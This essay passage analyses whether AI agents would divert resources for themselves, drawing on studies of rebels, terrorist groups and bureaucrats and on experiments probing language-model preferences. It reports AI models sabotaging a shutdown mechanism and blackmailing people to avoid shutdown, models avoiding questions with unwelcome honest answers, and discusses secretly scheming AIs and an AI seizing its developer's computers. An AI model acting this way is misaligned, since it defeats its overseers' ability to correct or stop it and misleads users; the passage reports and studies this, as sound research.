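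Investors may also want private rewards. A fighter who expects to become a minister after victory has only postponed his consumption. UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states — and others break them* describes a 2025 book by the political scientist Kai Thaler on what rebels do once they rule. Thaler, who worked mainly on Nicaragua, Liberia and Uganda, argues that two parts of a movement's ideology affect whether the new rulers build up state institutions or centralize power for personal gain: how far it wants to change society, and whether it means to benefit the population or a narrow group. He warns that even movements that set out to build a stronger state may become authoritarian.

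### Theft and paperwork in secret organizations

Shapiro and Siegel, in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, found that private gain is a problem even in terrorist organizations, though few people would choose such dangerous work for the salary. The leader of the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center testified that he had been short of money, at a time when al-Qaeda's businesses in Sudan could support thousands of followers.

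They explain this with a model in which a leader funds attacks through a middleman. For security, the leader can observe only whether an attack succeeds, so the middleman can keep some of the money and blame a failure on bad luck. The leader punishes him mainly by no longer using him, because a man punished more harshly might go to the police. If middlemen are greedy enough and the budget is tight enough, the leader stops funding attacks and spends the money on other things. Governments that cut a group's income may therefore see little effect until the income falls to a threshold, below which cooperation inside the group starts to break down. Here private consumption limits an organization's power as premise 2 describes, and the public benefits.

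Al-Qaeda should be a hard case for this theory, because it vetted its members and had a reputation for unity. Yet in February 1999 its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, e-mailed a cell in Yemen to complain that $10,085 of the $22,301 it had received had gone to salaries. He and his colleagues had been on half pay for five months. He also asked why the cell had spent $1,573 on a guesthouse with one guest. The recipient quit the network in response. Another member, Jamal al-Fadl, stole from al-Qaeda and then asked the American government for protection.

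Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, looked for similar trouble in 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups since 1880 and found that 57 described significant conflicts between what leaders and members wanted. These conflicts include quarrels over goals, tactics and targets, so the figure doesn't measure greed alone. Members of the Weatherman group, an American left-wing organization of the 1970s, argued about how much effort to put into violence and how much into political organizing, which people can disagree about even if they want nothing for themselves.

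Leaders responded with paperwork, which is dangerous in a secret organization. Twenty-five memoirs mention records or other monitoring that could have helped the police. In 1986, French police seized a large store of documents from the Basque group ETA and used them in damaging raids. Yet when police caught one of ETA's top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the organization. Shapiro and Siegel argue that leaders accept this risk because they need a record of who performed badly, especially when they have few people to choose from and may soon be dead or in prison themselves. Honest members would make only some of these records unnecessary, as with Afghanistan's purchasing controls.

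### Officials who care about policy

Many civil servants accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs divided officials into five types. Climbers want money, prestige and power, and conservers want security and an easy life. The other three also care about something beyond themselves: zealots about a narrow policy, advocates about their bureau or a broader programme, and statesmen about society as a whole. According to Conybeare's summary in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (1984), Downs argued that climbers dominate a bureau's early years and favour larger budgets because these help their careers.

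A zealot in Downs's sense need not want more output. One in a licensing office may want it to issue fewer licences. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses the word similarly in a model of why a legislature would give such people power. Its slackers care only about pay and effort, while its zealots also care about policy but disagree with the legislature about it.

To illustrate the model, suppose a legislature wants the water in a reservoir at a target level. The weather leaves it 6 centimetres too low, exactly right or 6 centimetres too high, each equally often. The official in charge can raise or lower the level in advance, within limits that the legislature sets, and these limits are his discretion. If he makes the effort to study the river, he will know what the weather will do. A zealot who cares about wetlands wants the water 2 centimetres above the target.

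| What the weather does | No adjustment | Zealot who hasn't studied | Expert zealot, no limit | Expert zealot, limit of 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm too low | −6 | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| On target | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 cm too high | +6 | +8 | +2 | +2 |
| Average distance from target | 4 | 4.7 | 2 | 1.3 |

A zealot who hasn't studied the river adds 2 centimetres every time. He knows no more than the legislature does, so it should give him no discretion. An expert zealot brings the water closer to the target than a fixed rule does, even though he also pushes it towards the level he prefers. The legislature does best if it lets him adjust the level by up to 6 centimetres. When the weather leaves the water 6 centimetres too low, he would like to add 8, but the limit stops him at 6, which brings the water to the target.

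An expert slacker would be better still, because he has no view about wetlands and would hit the target every time. But he gains nothing from a well-kept reservoir, so he won't study the river. In the model, private jobs also pay more than government jobs, so he leaves after his first term.

The zealot has a reason to study the river. If he can adjust the level by up to 6 centimetres but only guesses, the water ends up an average of 4 centimetres from his target. If he knows the river, the average is 0.7, so knowledge is worth about 3.3 centimetres to him each term. If he dislikes the effort of learning as much as 4.5 centimetres of error, one term isn't enough to justify it but two terms are, even if he also gives up pay that he values at 1 centimetre. He will study only if he expects to keep his job, which is why Gailmard and Patty defend secure tenure in the civil service.

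The legislature thus gives officials influence over policy in exchange for expertise, and only zealots value that influence. Gailmard and Patty call it "policy rents". In the reservoir example, the water therefore stands 2 centimetres too high in two cases out of three. Niskanen's budget maximizer costs the sponsor money by producing too much, whereas the zealot reduces the sponsor's control over what the bureau does. The zealot's bureau becomes more capable and more independent, and its budget need not grow.

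The bargain fails if the zealot's wishes are too far from the legislature's, because the legislature then prefers the fixed rule. It can also fail if nearly all candidates are zealots, because each can take a better-paid job and leave the studying to his successor. Real governments have more options than the legislature in the model, which can't pay bonuses for expertise or punish officials for bad outcomes.

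Low pay helps to select zealots, much as a rebel group's lack of money helps to select the committed recruits Weinstein calls investors. Organizations that offer less private gain may therefore get members with stronger aims of their own. AI could change this if developers can build expertise into a system without offering it influence. Such a system could be the expert slacker the legislature wants, provided it really had no view about wetlands.

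### Volunteers and forgotten failures

All these organizations relied on people who chose to join. A man who didn't want poverty and early prayers could avoid becoming a monk, but if a roads office imposed the same terms on its present staff, most of them would resign. The Cistercians therefore show what willing people can do without private gain, not what would happen if a reformer took it away from everyone else.

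Successes are also easier to find than failures. Suppose 100 communities of hermits renounce property, 95 break up within a few years, and the other five become rich abbeys. Historians will find the charters of those five and hardly any trace of the rest, so renunciation will look like a reliable route to wealth. Research on civil wars has a similar gap, because the usual definition, which Weinstein cites, only includes conflicts that kill at least 1,000 people. This excludes most idealists who were arrested in the first month.

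The people who did give up private gain still wanted other things. Monks hoped for salvation, Plato's guardians would have had their honours, and rebels wanted victory and perhaps a post in the new government. These hopes partly replaced wages as a reason to work. By the earlier model of effort, many monks and rebels probably worked hard enough without a private share for their organizations to benefit from not giving them one, but only because they expected something else in return. An AI subagent may work without any such expectation. It may also share an aim with its copies from the start, whereas a monastery had to teach its aim to each novice.

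## Whether AI agents want anything for themselves

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that AI systems working for the state can depart from a government's wishes because of biased training data or badly specified objectives, but not out of self-interest. This lack of self-interest is premise 3 of the diversion argument, and researchers have begun to test it, mostly indirectly, by letting AI systems choose between tasks, topics and rewards.

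### What would count as private consumption

An AI consumes privately if it gives up task success or money for something that serves only itself. Suppose the AI head of the roads office has €100,000 of computing time and needs €90,000 of it to plan the year's repairs. If it spends €20,000 writing essays about consciousness that nobody asked for, and plans the repairs badly with the rest, it has consumed privately. If it spends the €20,000 on traffic simulations that turn out to be useless, the spending is passive waste. If it saves the €20,000 in case it needs more computing next year, it is accumulating.

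This definition requires that somebody lose something, but not that the AI enjoy writing essays or experience anything at all. The council loses the computing time either way. A model that discusses philosophy when a user lets it pick the topic has a preference, in the sense that it tends to choose one thing over another, but it has taken nothing from the user. Most experiments so far measure preferences, and in very few does the model or anyone else lose anything when the model acts on them.

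### Paying to reach a favourite topic

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, attached a price to acting on a preference. They tested three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a virtual building with four rooms. Each room held 20 letters, and the model replied to every letter it opened. One room had letters about subjects the model had earlier said it would like to discuss, such as consciousness. The other three rooms had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

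Each model had ten sessions in which it could read whatever it liked. In another ten, it received 200 coins after its fourth letter, and the rooms began to charge for entry: 20 coins for the favourite topics, 2 for the criticism and 10 for the others. In the last ten, the rooms paid the agent similar sums to enter, with 2 coins for the favourite room and 20 for the criticism. The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session in the favourite and critical rooms.

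| Model | Free choice: favourite / criticism | Favourite costs most: favourite / criticism | Criticism pays most: favourite / criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Opus 4 read more about its favourite topics than anything else in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 did too, until it could earn more by reading the criticism. Sonnet 3.7 hardly had a favourite, and when the rooms paid coins, it repeatedly entered and left the one that paid most, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

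Sonnet 4 still chose its favourite topics about a quarter of the time when there was a tenfold difference in price. Tagliabue and Dung argue that this shows a strong preference, because such a difference should have nearly wiped out demand. But the real price was low, because the agents paid to enter a room, not to read each letter. An agent could read all 20 favourite letters for 20 coins and have 180 left. The coins also had no use. As Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge, nobody told the agents what the coins were for, so an agent gave up nothing it needed by spending them.

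The averages also seem to include the four letters that each agent read before the rules changed. When criticism paid most, Sonnet 4 began in its favourite room in eight sessions out of ten and read only 2.5 letters there on average. It may have read most of those letters before it could earn coins elsewhere.

Opus 4 did something that looks more like leisure. It spent much of its time not reading, wrote in its diary that it needed to pause and absorb what it had read, and sometimes refused to go on without a break. It could have answered more letters in that time. But its instructions described it only as an AI agent reading letters, waiting and reasoning was one of its available actions, and the software prompted it every 30 seconds to write in the diary. Its pauses and diary entries therefore aren't good evidence that it was shirking.

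### Agents with no task

If AI agents want things for themselves, they might show it when nobody gives them work. Szeider (2025) tested this situation in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, telling six models from four companies that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, in which it could write to a memory and send messages to the person running the experiment.

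In all six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on projects. One o3 agent designed an algorithm inspired by the way ants find food, wrote a program to test it and looked for mistakes in its own code. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on philosophical questions about itself. In some other runs, agents ran experiments on their own behaviour, and one incorrectly predicted what it would do next.

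No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended, though each could have sent a message asking for either. This is some evidence that the agents didn't want resources or survival. However, the runs were short, and the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so an agent that explored was more or less doing what it had been told.

Other tests suggest that some AI agents may want to survive. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These agents might want survival for themselves, but an agent with unfinished work also has reason to resist, since it can't finish the work after being shut down. Researchers could test which explanation fits by trying to shut down agents that have finished everything they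 were asked to do. If an agent still resisted, it would be harder to attribute its resistance to unfinished work.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models free time too. When the models could write about anything, they produced very similar essays, most often about memory and attention. Another model classed 84 percent of the essays as contemplative. When the models also had a computer and web access, they did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more with the time.

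These sessions suggest what an AI might spend resources on if it diverted them, but they don't show that it would.

### Preferences that don't change the work

Some of the strongest claims about what AI systems want come from their answers to hypothetical questions. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The larger models were quite consistent, in that a model that preferred A to B and B to C nearly always preferred A to C. The largest models preferred C to A in fewer than 1 percent of such cases.

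If a model ranks outcomes consistently, researchers can calculate how much of one thing it would trade for another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, a preference Mazeika and colleagues call selfish. Models also tended to favour outcomes that gave AIs more power without force, while larger models ranked coercive power low. But the models only had to answer "A" or "B" in these tests, and their answers did not affect their own wellbeing or any American's.

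Later work questions how consistent the rankings are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies one feature of an outcome at a time and checks whether a model's preference moves steadily in one direction. For example, a model that likes free time should prefer two hours to one and three hours to two. Current models fail these checks often enough that the paper recommends some scepticism about claims of "emergent values". Hadfield and Koh also think the evidence on AI behaviour is insufficient, and cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that disputes whether language models have stable preferences.

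Even a stable ranking might have no effect on an AI's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes in the same way, and found that the rankings predicted about 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write contest entries: essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low, and other models judged the two without knowing which was which.

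The judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither a larger difference between the two outcomes nor time to reason raised that rate. But when the models read a few sentences about the importance of the contest and the need to do well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 percent of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but the prospect of an outcome they claimed to prefer did not lead them to do it.

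The models did respond to outcomes they had probably learned to reject. Among models that didn't refuse outright, entries for a contest that would fund something harmful were better than entries for a contest that funded nothing in particular only 40.5 percent of the time. This resembles a clerk who slows down an order he disapproves of more than one who wants something for himself.

The prizes in the main comparison were things like saved lives, saved animals and new policies. None was for the model itself, so the experiment mainly tested whether models would work harder for a cause. A model might still work harder for more computing time or a longer memory. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. Still, rankings like GPT-4o's have so far not provided the kind of evidence needed to conclude that the model would sacrifice an American's wellbeing for its own, or even work a little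 harder for its own.

### Tedious work and low effort

Leisure is one of the hardest private benefits to measure in AI, as it was in human organizations. Wang and colleagues came closer than most to measuring it because their models had to do the tasks they chose. In each trial, a model chose between a short task and one exactly twice as long. The tasks ranged from tedious ones, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, to creative ones, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.

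Most models chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues argue that a preference for brevity doesn't fully explain this, because the models were more likely to write long answers when the task was creative. They also note that tedium aversion is bad for business, because many customers want AI specifically for tedious work.

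But temperature conversions, unlike metaphors, have right and wrong answers. If a model gets one conversion in 200 wrong, it has a 67 percent chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right, but only a 45 percent chance with a list of 160. A model that had learned to avoid errors would therefore choose the short list even if it found nothing tedious. Researchers could test this by giving the model a calculator that made mistakes almost impossible. If it still chose the short list, avoiding errors would be a less likely explanation.

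Choosing the short list also gave the user what he had asked for, because he had offered both. Similarly, if a manager asks an employee whether he would rather file 80 forms or 160, the employee isn't shirking by choosing 80, even if he chooses it out of laziness.

The same study reports that the models preferred what it calls leisure. Wang and colleagues had an AI invent questions that would produce answers similar to the models' free writing, then mixed these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model liked the invented questions best. A model would typically choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97 percent of the time. However, the leisure questions were the only ones written by an AI, and the models also preferred well-written questions in general, so they may have been choosing a style as much as a subject.

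Another of the study's findings seems worse for users. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The managers who wanted a quiet life behaved similarly when they put off closing a factory. If an AI head of the roads office could choose which problems to work on, it might leave the failing bridge until last because nobody wants to hear about it. The council would be worse off, even though the AI would gain nothing except avoiding that kind of conversation.

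#### Training on cost and length

Low effort can also come from training. Developers pay for every word a model produces, and some penalize long answers during training. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.1 for each page of reasoning. A second page that raises the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 95 percent adds 0.15 points on average, which is more than the penalty, so the model learns to write it. A third page that raises the chance to 98 percent adds only 0.03, so the model learns to stop after two. A user who needs a correct answer would have paid for the third page. He sees a model that doesn't try hard enough, but it is the developer who saves money.

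Low effort by an AI agent is not leisure, because the agent gets nothing for stopping. A clerk who finishes early has the afternoon free, whereas an AI agent that finishes early usually stops running. If low effort were leisure for AI agents, they should use less computing on a job when they can keep what is left. An experimenter could test this by telling an agent that any computing it doesn't use on a job will go to a free-time session afterwards. If its work got worse only when it could keep the computing, it would be consuming privately.

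Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that much low effort is passive. The appeal to do well in the contest was like Consip's offer to overpaying Italian buyers, and the models' work clearly improved in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. An employee protecting his leisure would probably need more than a reminder that the work was important. If the waste is passive, better instructions can recover much of it without the AI giving up anything it wants.

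### Agents that handle real money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to employees who asked, and ignored a customer's offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15.

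The agent gained nothing from these mistakes, and the customers got the discounts and the cheap cubes. In a human shop, an owner might suspect that the manager was favouring his friends, but this agent seems to have negotiated poorly and been easy to persuade. Its lack of private wants did not keep the money in the business, because other people still wanted things for themselves.

Some of the trouble may be incompetence with money. In Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins, even though it had plenty left and the software had reported this.

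The shop is weak evidence that AI agents don't divert money, because it gave the agent so little to spend it on. A human manager can take cash home, but it isn't clear what a shopkeeping AI could have bought from a snack supplier for its own benefit. A better test would give an agent a real budget and a supplier that also sold something models choose when they have no assigned task, such as more computing for unassigned projects. The purchase would count only if the agent made it unprompted, since a shopping agent that orders a plant because a user told it to buy itself a present is following an instruction.

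### Imitation, instructions and wants

Language models learn from human writing, in which people complain about boring work, enjoy philosophy and fear death. A model might choose metaphors over temperature conversions because a person in the text would. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. Alternatively, a model may play whatever part the prompt suggests. An agent that receives coins in a virtual building may collect them because characters in games do.

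In their second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, with possible scores from 42 to 294. Small changes to the prompt could shift the scores substantially. Opus 4 scored about 178 on average, but 204 when the instructions also asked it to format its answer as computer code. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 after first reading an unrelated conversation between two people on a park bench. The answers were consistent with one another within each version of the prompt, but because the scores changed between versions, it's hard to treat any one of them as a model's stable assessment of its own wellbeing.

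If an AI head embezzles from a council, the council loses the money whether the AI wanted something or was imitating an embezzler. But the cause affects how the council can prevent it from happening again. If the prompt caused the behaviour, the council can stop it by changing the prompt. If the AI learned the behaviour from human text in general, it may appear in many different situations, and developers may have to train it away. If the AI has a stable want, it may find another way to satisfy it after the council blocks the first.

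Some tests could tell these explanations apart:

- Researchers could change the role in the prompt. A model that avoids tedious work when the prompt calls it an AI, but not when it calls it a conscientious clerk, is probably playing a part.
- They could compare a finished model with its base model, the version that has learned only to continue text. A preference that the base model shares probably comes from the text. Wang and colleagues list the absence of this comparison among their study's limitations.
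- They could vary the price while leaving the role alone. An agent with a stable want should buy less of what it likes as the price rises, more when it has a larger budget, and nothing once it has had enough. The price has to be something the agent needs, such as money for a task that it will fail without.
- They could block one route to the preferred activity and see whether the agent looks for another.

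A model that imitates people well could pass any one of these tests, since human writing is full of people who buy less when prices rise. Passing all of them would be harder if the prompts gave the model no reason to act like a person with wants. The models would also have to believe that nobody was testing them. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less in their study because it isn't obvious which choice the experimenters would have considered right. In an experiment on embezzlement, the right choice would be obvious.

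The published experiments so far support a limited version of premise 3. Models have fairly consistent tastes in tasks and topics, and some will pay a nominal price to follow them. None of the experiments above found an agent giving up real money or the success of an assigned task for something that served only itself, but none gave agents a good opportunity to do so.

### Paying AIs on purpose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AIs with their own goals should be able to make contracts and own property. They want to prevent conflict between people and AIs. If people can switch off or retrain such an AI whenever they like, it has a reason to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to switch it off sooner. Trade would give both sides something to lose by fighting.

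For example, suppose an AI could gain €20 million by seizing its developer's computers, but nobody would deal with it again. If it can't own anything, it loses nothing by seizing them. But if it can earn €3 million a year by working, it gains more from seven years of cooperation than from the seizure. The argument holds only if the AI has lasting goals, cares about the future and can trust people to pay.

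Wang and colleagues' study, which Salib and Goldstein supervised, suggests that AI preferences might provide a basis for trade between people and AIs. Zhou and Ackerman's results pose a difficulty for that idea, at least with current models, because trade requires an AI to do something in exchange for what it prefers. If a promised reward doesn't change an AI's work, people get nothing in return for providing it.

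*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, makes a narrower proposal. It considers AIs that secretly have aims their developers would reject but are still too weak to be sure of achieving them, and suggests paying such an AI if it reveals its aims or works honestly. An AI that took the money would be a private consumer only if it spent it on itself rather than on a cause, such as building more roads.

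A developer could also give an AI what it seems to want when doing so requires very little. Anthropic already does something like this. Tagliabue and Dung describe how it has allowed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to end abusive conversations, which it explains partly as research on the models' welfare. If Claude uses the option for its own sake, Claude benefits and the abusive customer loses the rest of his conversation.

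### Whether satisfied wants restrain growth

All these schemes would deliberately create private consumption, so if the diversion argument is right, they might also restore the limit that private consumption puts on organizational power. Whether they would depends on how much the AI wants and whether it is ever satisfied.

If an AI's wants are cheap enough to satisfy easily, they are too small to hold an organization back. Take again the organization that earns 10 percent a year and, if it reinvests everything, is 117 times its original size after 50 years. Suppose it starts with €100 million, and its AI wants only €100,000 of computing a year for its own projects. The organization still reaches about 116 times its original size, because the AI consumes 1 percent of the return in the first year and a smaller share as the organization grows.

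The AI's consumption could be a larger restraint if every copy had the same want. Suppose the organization runs one copy for each €100,000 it owns, and each copy consumes €2,500 a year beyond the computing it needs to do its job. With €100 million, the organization runs a thousand copies, which consume €2.5 million, a quarter of the first year's return. Because the number of copies grows with the organization, it grows just as slowly as one whose human members always take a quarter of the return. But the organization would have a strong reason to run copies that want nothing for themselves.

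An AI that can be satisfied is also easier to make a deal with. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of seizing resources worth €1 billion, and its developer offers it €1 million, which it believes it has a 95 percent chance of receiving. If it has no use for more than €1 million, it should accept, because the offer gives it a 95 percent chance of getting all it wants and a seizure attempt gives it only 10 percent. If it values every extra euro equally, the attempt is worth €100 million to it on average and the offer only €950,000, so it should refuse. Wants that a small sum can satisfy therefore restrain an AI's own attempts to gain power more than they restrain the growth of the organization it works for.

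Yet even a modest want can give an AI an instrumental reason to accumulate wealth if the want has to be met indefinitely. An AI that wants €100,000 of computing every year forever needs a fund of €2.5 million at a return of 4 percent. If each fund has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, a second fund reduces the chance of losing everything to 1 percent, and a third to 0.1 percent. Each new fund is worth less to the AI than the one before, but there is always some reason to add another. A developer that reliably kept its promises would remove most of the AI's reason to accumulate, which is one argument for giving such an AI property that nobody can take away.

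Property would also give the AI a use for money it hadn't earned. The roads office's first AI head had nothing to gain from an overpriced asphalt contract. If it had its own bank account, it could draw a salary from the council and also take a kickback from the asphalt supplier.

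## Where resources go when subagents consume nothing

Suppose the AI subagents in the roads office have no bank accounts and want nothing for themselves. At the end of the year, they have €2 million left over, as the budget maximizer did after his costs fell. They could return it to the council or spend it on the road repairs that all of them want. The subagent that plans bridges could spend it on bridges. They could also spend it on raising the score the council uses to judge the office, or keep it as a reserve.

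The fourth premise of the diversion argument is that unconsumed resources go to collective goals. This clearly holds only if the money goes into road repairs. The fifth premise is that accumulating more resources serves collective goals, which depends on whether a reserve would help the office reach its goal. The evidence on both premises is mostly theoretical because organizations made up of AI agents are too new for anyone to have followed their accounts for long.

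### Returning the money

A faithful agent returns the €2 million without being asked, but any other agent returns it only if the council knows about the money and can demand it.

The council might learn what the work really costs by making agents compete for it. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson quote a paper which argues that an employer who can auction a job among several otherwise identical agents can choose the one who will take the smallest rent. They think competition might be stronger among AI agents than among people, because copying an AI is easier than training a person. The roads work costs €3 million, but the council is paying €5 million. If three other AI systems could do the same work, each could win the contract by asking for less, and the price would fall towards €3 million.

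The office then has nothing left over, and the council has up to €2 million more. If the council spends that money on increasing its own power, it strengthens itself instead of the office whose subagents saved the money.

### Copies that share an aim

A surplus is most likely to go toward a joint goal if all the subagents share that goal and keep it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might work with emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Since emulations imitate people, they might still enjoy a pleasant office, but what matters in his account is that they accept being deleted.

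The superorganism saves an emulation at its most alert and tests its loyalty, for example by staging situations in which it could betray the group. For each short task, it starts a copy from the saved state and deletes it afterwards. Copies that ran for longer might develop different aims as their experiences diverged. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of changing its aims on any given day, only about 25 of 1,000 copies would still have their original aims after a year. If the superorganism replaced every copy daily, about 990 would still have them at the end of each day.

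Shulman expected superorganisms to do well in competition. They could train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of computing, a small advantage in productivity would let them outbid other emulations for hardware. They could also take greater risks in war. An attack that would destroy the enemy but kill 90 percent of the attacker's population would horrify people who wanted to live, but a superorganism could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace its lost members. Members who don't mind dying may therefore add more to an organization's power than members who only do without perks.

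The subagents' shared aim has to be about something other than themselves. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply by the economist Robin Hanson, points out that emulations gain little from sharing values if those values put the individual first. If 1,000 copies all want to keep running and there is only enough computing for 500, they still have to fight over it despite having identical values.

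A shared aim might also help copies keep money from their sponsor. Shulman thought a superorganism could limit the number of its copies to keep its profits high, even if no law did so. By the same reasoning, if all the bidders for the roads contract were copies with one aim, each could ask for €5 million. To avoid this, the council would need bidders with different aims.

Hanson doubted that shared values would bring as much coordination as Shulman expected. For example, two copies that both want good roads can still send their crews to fix the same pothole. Keeping values the same could also take a lot of resources, because a large mind's values may be hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

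Deleting copies also throws away what they have learned. A copy that gets 0.1 percent better at its job each day is 44 percent more productive after a year, and a daily reset would prevent that gain. Shulman proposed saving a new version whenever a copy had learned something useful. But Hanson pointed out that copies which adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind. A single version that is good on average might be much worse at planning bridges than a copy that had specialized in them.

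Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop running once it could no longer pay for its computing. He concluded that shared values might make organizations somewhat larger than they are now, but he saw no reason to expect one to cover the whole world.

Hanson's objection about lost learning is weaker for current AI subagents. Many are copies of one model that stop running when their task ends, so their developers already accept losing what each copy learned. But his objection about coordination still applies, since two copies of a model can duplicate each other's work as easily as two emulations can.

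### Subagents with different aims

Suppose one of the office's subagents wants roads and another wants parks. Neither consumes anything, and neither cares about the other's project. They need a way to divide the money.

Economists often use Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, to predict or choose a division. It starts from what each side would have if the talks failed, which is its fallback. Each side's gain is what it gets from a deal minus its fallback, and the Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains:

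(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ measure how well the two sides do under the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their fallbacks. If they have 100 units to divide and both get nothing without a deal, an equal split gives a product of 50 × 50, or 2,500. A split of 60 to 40 gives 2,400. If the roads subagent could keep 20 units without a deal, the solution would be 60 for roads and 40 for parks, because each side would then gain 40 over its fallback.

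Maximizing the sum of the subagents' gains instead of the product can send the whole surplus to one subagent's objective. For example, suppose there are 100 units to divide, and the roads subagent scores 3 points for each unit spent on roads while the parks subagent scores 2 for each unit spent on parks. The sum is 300 when roads get everything and 250 under an equal split. The product is still largest at an equal split, because multiplying one side's score by a constant doesn't change which division gives the largest product.

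A subagent can also take the surplus without bargaining if it controls the account and the others can't see what it spends. If the roads subagent does this to fund more roads, the parks subagent loses as much as it would to an embezzler, even though the roads subagent keeps nothing for itself.

As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the deal with the largest product also has the largest geometric mean. The researcher Scott Garrabrant uses the term "geometric rationality" for the general practice of maximizing geometric means. He interprets Nash bargaining as the choice of someone who doesn't know which side they will be on and wants the highest geometric mean of what they might get. If either side gains nothing, the mean is zero, so this rule won't sacrifice one subagent completely to the other.

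Garrabrant relates this to Kelly betting, a rule for how much of one's money to risk. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make a bet that has an even chance of tripling his stake or losing it. If he wants the highest average wealth, he stakes everything every time, and after ten bets he has one chance in 1,024 of having any money left. If he instead maximizes the geometric mean, he stakes a quarter of his money each time, and his wealth typically grows about 6 percent per bet. A composite agent that followed the same rule would have a reason to keep a reserve, even if none of its subagents cared about safety.

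### Agreeing to grow

The two subagents may agree to grow the fund even though they disagree about how to use it. If they divide 100 units equally now, each gets 50. If they reinvest everything at 10 percent a year for ten years, they have 259, and each gets about 130. An organization whose human members consumed a quarter of the returns would have 206 units after ten years, or 103 for each project.

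The roads subagent prefers 130 units of roads to 50, and the parks subagent prefers 130 units of parks to 50. To an outsider, the organization would seem to want growth, though neither subagent wants growth for its own sake. This supports premise 5 by showing that collective growth doesn't require a collective purpose.

But both subagents have to be patient. If the roads subagent values 112 units next year the same as 100 now, then 130 units in ten years are worth only 42 to it today, and it would rather spend its 50 now. If it values 108 units next year the same as 100 now, the later payment is worth 60, and it prefers to wait. They also need a date to stop waiting. A subagent that doesn't mind waiting at all can always gain by waiting another year, so the organization might become very rich and never spend anything on roads.

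Growth can also shift bargaining power. Suppose the reinvested money buys machines and computers that the roads subagent operates. If talks fail after ten years, the roads subagent can keep 200 of the 259 units and the parks subagent can keep 10, while the other 49 are lost. Under Nash bargaining, each gets its fallback plus half of the 49, which is about 225 for roads and 35 for parks. The parks subagent would do better to take its 50 units today, so if it has a veto, it will refuse to let the fund grow.

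| Arrangement | Total | Roads | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and spend now | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Grow for ten years, members consume a quarter of returns | 206 | 103 | 103 |
| Grow for ten years, divide equally | 259 | 130 | 130 |
| Grow for ten years, roads has the stronger fallback | 259 | 225 | 35 |
| Divide now, invest separately at 8 percent | 216 | 108 | 108 |

In this example, the veto reduces the organization's growth by 159 units, three times the 53 units it would have lost if human members had consumed a quarter of the returns. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that an organization without private consumption can still have a strong internal restraint on its growth.

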